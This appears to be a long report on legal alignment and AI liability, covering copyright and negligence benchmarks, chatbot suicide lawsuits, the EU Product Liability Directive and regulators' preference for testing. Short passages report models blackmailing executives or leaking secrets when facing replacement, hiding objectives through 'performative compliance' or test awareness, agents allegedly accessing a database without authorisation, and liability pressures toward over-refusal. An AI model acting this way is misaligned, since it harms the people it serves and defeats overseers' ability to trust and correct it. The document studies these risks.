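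O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure what to require of private companies before they release an AI agent. They fear that an approval system could restrict innovation and personal freedom. They suggest milder options, such as making developers disclose which laws their agents are told to follow and how reliably they do so. They also suggest letting people cancel disadvantageous contracts that a lawless agent induced them to sign. This remedy would add to the developer's ordinary liability for harm.

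### How well models follow the law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested whether AI agents respect copyright when nobody draws their attention to it. The agents were given ordinary commercial jobs: choosing the main picture for a website, a design for a T-shirt or cap, or an image for a presentation to investors. Of the 200 photographs they could choose from, half were free to use because the US National Park Service had made them, and half were copyrighted pictures from a commercial library. The pictures came in pairs that looked alike, so an agent had to check a file's metadata to see whether the picture was protected.

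Hui and colleagues tested 11 models, running each job 240 times with each of four instructions. They also gave the jobs to 176 people without legal training. The table shows how often each group chose a copyrighted picture, as a range across models and jobs.

| Instruction | Seven proprietary models | Four open-weight models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 38–44% | 45–50% | 33–40% |
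| Respect intellectual property | 10–18% | 18–25% | 0–7% |
| Hurry | 40–48% | 48–55% | 33–39% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 20–38% | 52–67% | 46–50% |

Half the pictures were copyrighted, so an agent choosing at random would have broken the rule 50% of the time. When copyright was not mentioned, the models did only a little better. Hui and colleagues read the records of 100 violations and found that in about 45 the agent had never opened the file information. In about 25, the agent had opened it but either lost track of what it had read or assumed that the user already had the rights because the picture was in the project folder. A human employee might assume the same, sometimes correctly. In about ten, the agent recognised the risk and put the user's wishes first.

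A short reminder to respect intellectual property at least halved violations in every model, so the models could mostly comply but did not do so by default. Oddly, the proprietary models also did better when the user told them not to worry about licences. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of the subject may have led the models to take it into account. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse than chance.

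People who received the reminder did better than any model, but the percentages suggest that only about 15 people were tested on each combination of job and instruction. About one person in 45 broke the rule after the reminder, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, roughly the level of the best models. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

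Models do much better when a request is openly illegal. Hernandez Delgado cites an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. An agent choosing a photograph has a harder task, because it must notice a legal question that nobody has raised.

The same weakness appears with the duty of reasonable care, which is the basis of negligence law. In a small, informal experiment, a tester described five everyday plans to four models available in early 2026, running each version of the prompt 100 times. In one plan, the user wanted to throw bags of broken glass into the dumpster behind an apartment building. When the user asked for an opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly approved, scoring 4 on a scale from 1 (advises against) to 5 (approves). When the user asked it to consider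 only negligence law, it scored 1, and its answers identified the danger to sanitation workers. All four models were more cautious on average under the negligence wording. But Grok 4 scored about 4 under both wordings for an amateur roof repair that the tester thought clearly negligent. The experiment measured advice rather than conduct, and an AI model did much of the grading.

Other tests look at how an agent does its work as well as what it produces, since an advertisement can be truthful even though the agent illegally obtained the list of recipients. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents one such benchmark, MAC-Bench, and describes it as examining an agent's whole course of action when finishing the task conflicts with regulations.

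### Loopholes, gaps and unjust laws

An agent could obey the wording of a law but defeat its purpose. Suppose the magnesium company gives its tablets to ten employees, nine of them report sleeping better, and the agent writes, "Nine out of ten users slept better." The sentence is true, but a court would probably find it misleading. An agent trained only to avoid false statements might still write it.

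Kolt and colleagues would train agents in accepted legal reasoning, so that they treat the law as a guide to conduct and do not merely avoid penalties. Hernandez Delgado objects that an agent can follow the spirit of a law only by making moral and social judgements, which brings back the disagreements that the law was supposed to settle. Some of them do return, but an agent has much more to go on when working out what advertising law is for than when working out what is good for humanity. With advertising law, it can start from a text and a century of decisions, and a court can correct it.

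Few people would want an AI system that did only what the law requires. In most American states, for example, a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a drowning stranger. Kolt and colleagues therefore call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other methods should build on. Existing laws also rely on human limits. One person reading a neighbour's public posts does little harm, but an AI agent could compile files on a million people. Perfect obedience to the law can even be undesirable, as when a driver needs to break the speed limit to reach a hospital.

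Some laws are too unjust to obey. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime in the United States to help someone escape from slavery, and an AI system that followed it would have refused to help. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. But they recognise that a system that chooses which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law, and they suggest international human rights as one possible standard for deciding when to disobey.

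Kazeev and Phan consider laws that conflict with honesty. If a law requires a system to omit information, as Europe's "right to be forgotten" sometimes does, the system can comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission. If a government requires a system to assert something false, the developer must obey or leave the market. Boeglin likewise thinks a developer might reasonably refuse to align its systems with the laws of some countries. Each of these answers leaves the developer some choice of values, though much less than it has now.

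### Can an AI system intend to break the law?

Many crimes require a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires a person to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. The claim that software knows or intends anything is controversial.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law can treat an intention as a plan or disposition to bring something about, whether or not the system has any experiences. Courts can't observe human intent directly either, so they infer it from what people do. If the marketing agent's log records that it searched for clinical trials, found none and wrote "clinically proven" anyway, a court has the kind of evidence it would use against a human marketer. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it acted, so the record of its searches would be better evidence than its explanations.

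A regulator can also choose laws that don't require proof of intent. Under American consumer law, an advertisement can be deceptive regardless of what the seller intended, and the test for negligence is only whether someone was as careful as a reasonable person would have been.

### Is law an easier target than values?

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that developers would have no reliable way to make AI systems follow the law, even if everyone agreed that they should. Anthropic tested 16 models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and the company's. Every major model sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive or leaking secrets, and explicit instructions not to do so made this less common but did not stop it. The law clearly prohibits blackmail, so disagreement about values can't explain the result.

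O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of this. They say that agents will not follow the law by default, and that current training methods give no strong guarantee that they will.

Law makes good behaviour easier to define and grade. Hui and colleagues could label every photograph as free or protected before their test began, which nobody could do for a value such as harmony. Developers can use the same labels in training. But a model with a hidden objective could learn to obey the law only when it thinks someone is watching, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Existing law therefore supplies much of the standard that a duty to align was missing, but less of the evidence that a system meets it.

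Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure whether a system refuses unlawful requests, how often it needlessly refuses lawful ones, and whether it still complies with the law under pressure and over long conversations. Regulators would repeat the test after significant updates, monitor the system in use, and have the power to restrict it. The system would not have to be perfect. Hernandez Delgado compares it to a generally law-abiding professional who occasionally breaks a rule, within a legal system that expects and is prepared to catch such violations.

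A regulator would then have to decide what rate of violations to accept. On Copyright-Bench, all 11 models would have failed a 5% limit, even when reminded to respect intellectual property. Eight would have passed a 20% limit with the reminder, but none without it.

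## How courts judge a design after harm

Courts can hold a developer responsible for its AI system's behaviour even if no statute defines alignment or sets an acceptable rate of violations. A person injured by the system sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer should have designed it differently. Dozens of American lawsuits over chatbots are testing whether this works for language models, and the European Union has rewritten its liability rules to cover software.

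### The steps of a design-defect claim

A design defect is a flaw in the design that makes every unit of a product unreasonably dangerous. Suppose an electric heater keeps running after it falls over, and one of them sets fire to a flat. To win damages, the owner generally has to show that:

1. The heater is a product. Strict liability, which applies even to a careful manufacturer, covers products but not services such as a plumber's advice.
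2. The design is defective, meaning more dangerous than it should be.
3. A reasonable alternative design was available, such as a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over.
4. The defect caused the fire. If the heater was standing upright under a curtain, the missing switch made no difference.
5. The owner suffered damage that the law compensates, such as burns or ruined furniture.

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. The court considers how likely and how serious the injuries are, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

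California accepts both tests, and its risk-utility test favours the injured person. Once that person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In many other states, the injured person must prove that a better design existed. Most of the families suing OpenAI have sued in California.

### The Hand formula

Injured people usually claim negligence as well, which covers services as well as products. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand put its standard of reasonable care into algebra, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. A company owes a precaution if

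*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. The risk-utility test makes much the same comparison, but it judges the product's design and not the company's conduct.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 50 million users, and each year ten of them die by suicide after conversations in which a better design might have saved them. The court values each death at $10 million. With so many users, *P* × *L* (the probability of harm times the size of the loss) becomes the loss a safeguard can be expected to prevent in a year.

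| Safeguard | Extra yearly cost (*B*) | Extra deaths prevented | Loss prevented (*P* × *L*) | Does the company owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically stop dangerous conversations and offer a crisis line | $30 million | 8 | $80 million | Yes |
| Also have a person review every flagged conversation | $60 million | 1 | $10 million | No |

The $30 million includes the nuisance to users whose harmless conversations the safeguard interrupts, such as a student writing about *Hamlet*.

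The result depends heavily on *P*. If the deaths were ten times rarer, the automatic safeguard would prevent a loss of only $8 million, and the company would not be required to add it. Usually only the company has the data to estimate *P*. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company that publishes such a figure can hardly argue that it did not foresee these conversations, but the figure does not show how many of them another design would have changed.

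Juries rarely see the formula. They hear an instruction about reasonable care and weigh the considerations themselves, so two juries may reach different verdicts on the same chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She challenged design choices including characters that presented themselves as real people, weak age checks, and the lack of any way to exclude sexual content.

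In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and let the rest of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as covering the app's defaults, its reinforcement loops and its lack of safeguards.

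A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, while a character's opinion that life is pointless is plainly expression. Training is harder to classify because a developer who rewards a model for emotional intimacy makes a design choice that shows only in the model's words. Most complaints about a model's values will have this problem, and a court could reasonably treat the same conversation as either a defect or expression.

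Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but left the question open for later in the case. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025).

She never had to answer it, because the case settled. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing on 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of what a complaint alleged, and no jury decided whether the design was defective. Other courts may follow the ruling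 but do not have to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

The complaint challenges the values OpenAI chose as well as its filters. It alleges that OpenAI's written guidelines once told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, shortly before releasing the model GPT-4o, the company told ChatGPT to stay in such conversations. If the case reaches trial, a jury may have to judge part of a model specification. OpenAI has a serious argument that abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager can also do harm. The jury would then face the kind of disagreement that makes alignment hard to define, though it would only have to consider one instruction and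 one death.

As an alternative design, the Raines point to technology OpenAI already had. According to the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that a block was feasible but weaker evidence that it would have worked, because a model can more easily recognise a request for song lyrics than a teenager's hints over several months.

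OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

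The Raines' lawyers could send Adam's messages to a safer model and show the jury how it would have replied, but they can't show how Adam would have responded to those replies.

### The other cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, including Raine, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says it is a service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims would fail, but the ordinary negligence claims would remain.

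The Habibs, the family in that article, lost their fifteen-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems, so OpenAI may find it harder to blame earlier risk factors than in the Raine case. Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his father told reporters, "We felt that our son is totally safe." Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury could ask whether most parents would have felt the same.

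A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case while similar claims went ahead in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was procedural and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective.

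None of the coordinated cases had produced a verdict by the start of December. The nearest precedents come from social media. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California found prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases make large awards against chatbot companies more plausible, but ChatGPT writes its own answers, while a social network mostly arranges what other people have written.

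### Suing over promises and future risks

State governments can sue without proving that a chatbot killed anyone. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, following one from Florida in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They cite some models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa also makes a claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

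As with a published model specification, a court can hold a company to its claims without deciding which values are good, but the company can reduce its liability by promising less.

Four advocacy groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It seeks a court order instead of compensation. The groups cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. An order could change how companies train and test their models before a worse incident occurs. But California law lets private plaintiffs bring such a claim only if they have themselves lost money or property, so the groups must first show such a loss.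 If they won, the judge would still have to write an order specific enough to enforce, much as a legislature would have to when writing a statute.

### Foreseeability and opaque designs

Negligence law does not make people pay for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury.

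Suppose an AI agent that manages the heating in a block of flats closes the ventilation to save fuel, and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant. The developer could say that it never imagined this sequence of events and could not have predicted it from the model's billions of parameters.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not benefit from the opacity of their own designs. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, and the article would relax the foreseeability standard where that choice made the harm more likely. It considers this change most urgent at the duty stage, when courts decide whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. Courts would adopt a general rule, for instance that developers of autonomous agents owe care to people whom the agents may physically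 injure, instead of asking in each case whether the developer could have foreseen the victim. The developer could still argue that it had been careful or that its conduct was too remotely connected to the injury.

Developers can fairly reply that opacity is only partly a choice. Nobody knows how to build a fully interpretable model with the abilities of a frontier model, so the alternative is often to build something much less useful or nothing at all. A court that treated every choice to use a neural network as culpable would come close to imposing strict liability. The argument for relaxing the standard is stronger when a developer has failed to take a feasible precaution, such as simple software that keeps the ventilation open regardless of what the agent decides.

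The change may also be less necessary than it seems. Courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened, and injury to tenants is a foreseeable risk of letting any system control their heating. Since January 2026, defendants in California cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute foreseeability and causation. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

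Foreseeability is harder for plaintiffs to prove when a human carries out the harmful act. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. A general duty for autonomous agents would not settle that case, because the gunman decided to shoot.

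### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, who is strictly liable for defects. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

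Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to learn after its release. The preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if a software update under the manufacturer's control caused the defect.

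The directive helps injured people most by making defects easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Once the AI Act's duty to reduce risks through design applies, a company's breach of it could therefore help an injured person win compensation.

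If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the harm, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may rebut that presumption. The preamble adds that claimants should not have to explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove.

The preamble says that information is not a product, which could revive the American argument over design and expression. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a column with dangerous advice about using grated horseradish on the skin did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite that case, although a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, responds to its reader.

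The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would need to bring a claim under another law. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

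A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could matter a great deal if a model had a hidden objective, because existing tests might well have missed it. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances.

### How much pressure liability can exert

Lawsuits have coincided with changes to chatbots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it planned to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

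American litigation can also uncover evidence that outside evaluators rarely see, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. A company's training records and staff messages might show which safeguards it rejected and why. A settlement may keep that evidence secret, and it prevents a ruling that would clarify what the law requires for other developers.

Plaintiffs choose which failures reach a court. A family may sue over a chatbot that discussed suicide with a teenager, but hardly anyone will sue over one that refused to discuss grief. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to refuse too many requests, as China's penalties for illegal content do. It also gives them little reason to correct small harms to many people, such as a slight political slant, because no single person loses enough to justify a lawsuit.

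Even if liability were certain, it would give a developer too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the Hand formula would require the developer to adopt a safeguard that removes the risk for $300 million a year. But if the developer has only $500 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and the safeguard would cost its shareholders six times what it saved them.

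The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts deal with this by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. He would also require developers to carry insurance. Developers would then pay for the catastrophic risk while they still had the money. But the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. After a near miss that caused $1 million of damage, punitive damages would usually be limited to about $9 million, far less than the cost of the safeguard.

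## Why regulators choose evaluation over a duty to align

Lawsuits put too little pressure on developers to prevent a catastrophe, which is one argument for rules that apply before any harm occurs. Legislators who write such rules for frontier models mostly ask for tests and safety plans. Some of the possible reasons for this are much stronger than others.

### How strong the preference is

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project that catalogues AI risks, worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents. They used language models to record which stages of an AI system's life each document covers, from planning and data collection to deployment and monitoring. The initiative reports that the documents mention risks most often at the deployment and monitoring stages, and concludes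 that current governance tends to favour late controls over early intervention.

This supports the premise that regulators choose evaluation over a duty to align less than it seems to. Pre-deployment evaluation belongs to a separate stage, verification and validation, and the published findings do not include that stage's rank. Most of the documents are also American, and the check on the method's accuracy is unfinished. The pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

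*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines governance texts from the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan and Brazil but not the United States or China. It identifies 382 relevant provisions, of which only 85, or 22%, are in binding law.

Evaluation and verification account for 136 of the provisions, but only six of those are binding. Four of the six require an evaluation, and only two apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act. According to the study's abstract, only the EU imposes such a duty on developers, but the detailed findings also include Korea.

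The 136 non-binding provisions are undemanding. Ninety allow or require self-assessment, and most of those that name a safety test set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Another 23 create institutes, testing schemes or reporting programmes without requiring anyone to submit to a test.

Schwab and colleagues did not look for duties on training or design, so their figures cannot show whether such duties are rarer than testing duties. They did find that governments write about evaluation far more often than they require it. Binding rules on how developers build general-purpose models are also rare outside China. Any explanation therefore has to cover both why governments write about testing so often and why the few legislatures that do bind developers require tests and plans rather than alignment.

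### Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between types of rule depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. If officials could find, monitor and enforce the best rule at no cost, any type would work.

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are expensive to measure |
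|---|---|---|
| **Firms are alike and their technology is stable** | Prescriptive or performance-based rule | Prescriptive rule |
| **Firms differ or their technology changes quickly** | Performance-based rule | Management-based rule |

A regulator can sometimes calculate a result instead of measuring it directly, as when it works out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the plant burns. Nobody can calculate a model's values from its training data, and tests of its behaviour are incomplete evidence. Alignment as a whole is therefore hard to measure, even though a narrow behaviour such as mentioning a crisis line is easy to check.

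Frontier developers use fairly similar methods at any one time, but those methods change quickly. AI companies in general differ far more, since some make tumour detectors and others make chatbots. A duty to align therefore belongs in the bottom right of the table, with management-based rules.

The framework explains why legislators have not prescribed an alignment method or set a general pass mark for values. But a management-based rule could equally require a plan for alignment, so the framework does not explain why the plans legislators require concentrate on catastrophic risks.

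### Why Coglianese favours management-based rules for AI

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) make an argument about general-purpose models similar to the one Coglianese made with Lazer in 2003. They rule out uniform prescriptive rules. They also doubt that regulators could monitor and enforce performance standards or liability well enough for these models, although both usually give companies more flexibility than prescriptive rules do.

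In their article comparing regulation to a leash, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop its developer from finding and correcting the problem. A rule requiring the developer to look for discrimination would let the developer use data on race to do so.

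They also cite evidence that management-based rules have worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food processors had to analyse their hazards. In both cases, though, researchers could measure the pollution or count the illnesses afterwards, and they would have no comparable figure for an AI system's hidden objectives.

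Coglianese and Crum's version of the rule would extend to training. The regulator would ask what goal the company has for its system, whether the regulator shares that goal, and whether training conveys it to the system, for example through a well-chosen loss function (the score that training is designed to reduce). They present these questions as risk management, but a company that had to answer them would have something close to a management-based duty to align.

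### Outputs are easier to observe than designs

An official who suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can open an account and ask it for that advice, but would learn almost nothing from reading the model's billions of parameters.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that rules about outcomes also have a legal advantage, because a court only has to decide whether the outcome occurred, and the test is the same for a machine as for a person. Such rules work well for reading medical scans, where a regulator could require an AI system to be as accurate as human doctors and raise the standard later. But most human activities have no agreed measure of performance. For those, the article suggests requiring the system to do at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

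The main objection is that observation becomes less useful as systems become more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier models with COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so a disclosure order would let any trained statistician assess it. A frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test, and Rost argues that even full access to its parameters and training logs would not solve this.

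Rost's comparison covers only six arrangements, all rated by one person, and some of the most capable systems in it are governed only by voluntary promises. The sample therefore can't show whether oversight weakens because the systems are capable or because the institutions are weak. However, other research has documented evaluation awareness well, and it affects the models that frontier laws cover. Officials can reasonably start with outputs because they are easy to observe, but that doesn't justify examining outputs alone.

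### No alignment method is proven enough to prescribe

A law that prescribes an alignment method needs a method that works. Current training can make good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, and this best explains why regulators have not imposed a prescriptive duty.

Governments often recommend tests, even though tests are unproven too. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions on testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is central to judging whether the model would help someone build a weapon. They found four on testing whether people can stop or override a system.

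A law can also require effort without naming a method. Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, so the duty becomes more demanding as tests improve. The GDPR takes a similar approach to privacy by design, and a legislature could do the same for alignment.

Regulators still have one good reason to be more cautious about training methods than about tests. A bad test wastes money and may create false confidence, but it doesn't change the model. If the law required a bad training method, that method would change the behaviour of products that hundreds of millions of people use.

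### Developers know more than regulators

Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns of "a dangerous dynamic" in which a few self-interested companies know about the risks and legislators rely on their expertise. Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms in general can usually find the cheapest way to reach a public goal, but have no motive of their own to pay for it or to reveal what they know.

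Testing is one way for governments to catch up in expertise. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 30 assign the evaluation to a national authority. Britain's AI Security Institute has built considerable expertise by testing models, although it has no statutory mandate and tests only those that companies choose to submit.

The same gap in knowledge should make governments wary of letting companies test their own systems, but self-assessment is the most common arrangement. Officials who can't judge a training method may also be unable to judge whether a developer chose an easy test. Their lack of knowledge is therefore a much better explanation for government testing than for laws that leave the testing to developers.

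### Tests leave methods open to innovation

In 2022, developers commonly had human raters judge the answers used in post-training. If a legislature had required this for all such answers, developers would have had to wait for an amendment before also using AI systems as judges, as they do now. A rule about test results would have let them add AI judges immediately.

Gaske (2023) argues in *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models* that a regulatory scheme can prioritise only two of three aims: promoting innovation, reducing systemic risk and giving companies clear requirements. California's SB 53 fits this pattern fairly well, because it pursues the first two aims and gives up clear requirements.

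Freedom to innovate is a strong argument against prescribing methods, including tests. It is not an argument against a management-based duty to align, which would also let developers choose how to train their models.

### Product safety law and testing institutes already exist

Legislators usually build on existing institutions. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, 113 of which existed before they took on that role. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the strongest evaluation duties come from the central bank. It tells banks to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers, which is ordinary practice for any important supplier.

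Regulators such as central banks can act quickly because they already supervise the companies concerned. But those companies mostly use AI rather than build it, so a central bank has little influence over how a developer trains its models. The EU also adapted existing regulation, basing much of its AI Act on the conformity assessments it uses for machines and toys.

Existing law also contains design duties, including the GDPR's, so regulators who borrow from it need not choose testing. AI safety institutes cannot have caused the original preference for testing, because governments only began creating them in 2023, after deciding that they wanted models tested. The institutes may reinforce that preference now, but few can act on what they find. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an evaluation body, and only the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers. Schwab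 and colleagues propose the influence of older institutions only as a hypothesis for further research.

### Testing postpones the choice of values

Legislators who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion can still agree to require its developer to test it. They have to settle the disagreement only if they also set a pass mark. New York City's law on hiring tools requires testing but sets no pass mark, so the city's legislators did not have to settle a disagreement of this kind.

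*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) observes that the more concrete a proposed rule is, the more it exposes conflicts between goals. A vague testing duty is therefore easier to pass than a list of values.

This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, since legislators seldom say that they are avoiding a decision. It also has exceptions, because legislatures evidently can choose values when enough people agree on them. Germany ranked human life above property in its rules for self-driving cars, and California listed 14 things that chatbots should not do with children. Requiring tests does not completely avoid the choice either. A legislature that requires tests for help with weapons but not for political bias has ranked those concerns. The explanation works best for the absence of a *general* duty to align, which would force a legislature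 to settle many disagreements at once.

### Industry opposition and California's SB 1047

Developers have reason to prefer tests they design themselves over a duty that could block a release. The history of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models, suggests that their opposition matters.

The bill, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The bill would also have required annual outside audits from 2026, according to Legal Dive. For a first violation, fines could have reached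 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations.

SB 1047 applied from before training until after release, and its ban on unreasonably risky releases went well beyond a duty to test. But it did not require developers to give their models any particular values.

People across the technology industry opposed SB 1047, including the researcher Fei-Fei Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. But after the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

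Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and was not based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He also feared that a law covering only large, expensive models would give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). After the veto, he said he would work with Li and other experts on a better-informed approach, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports.

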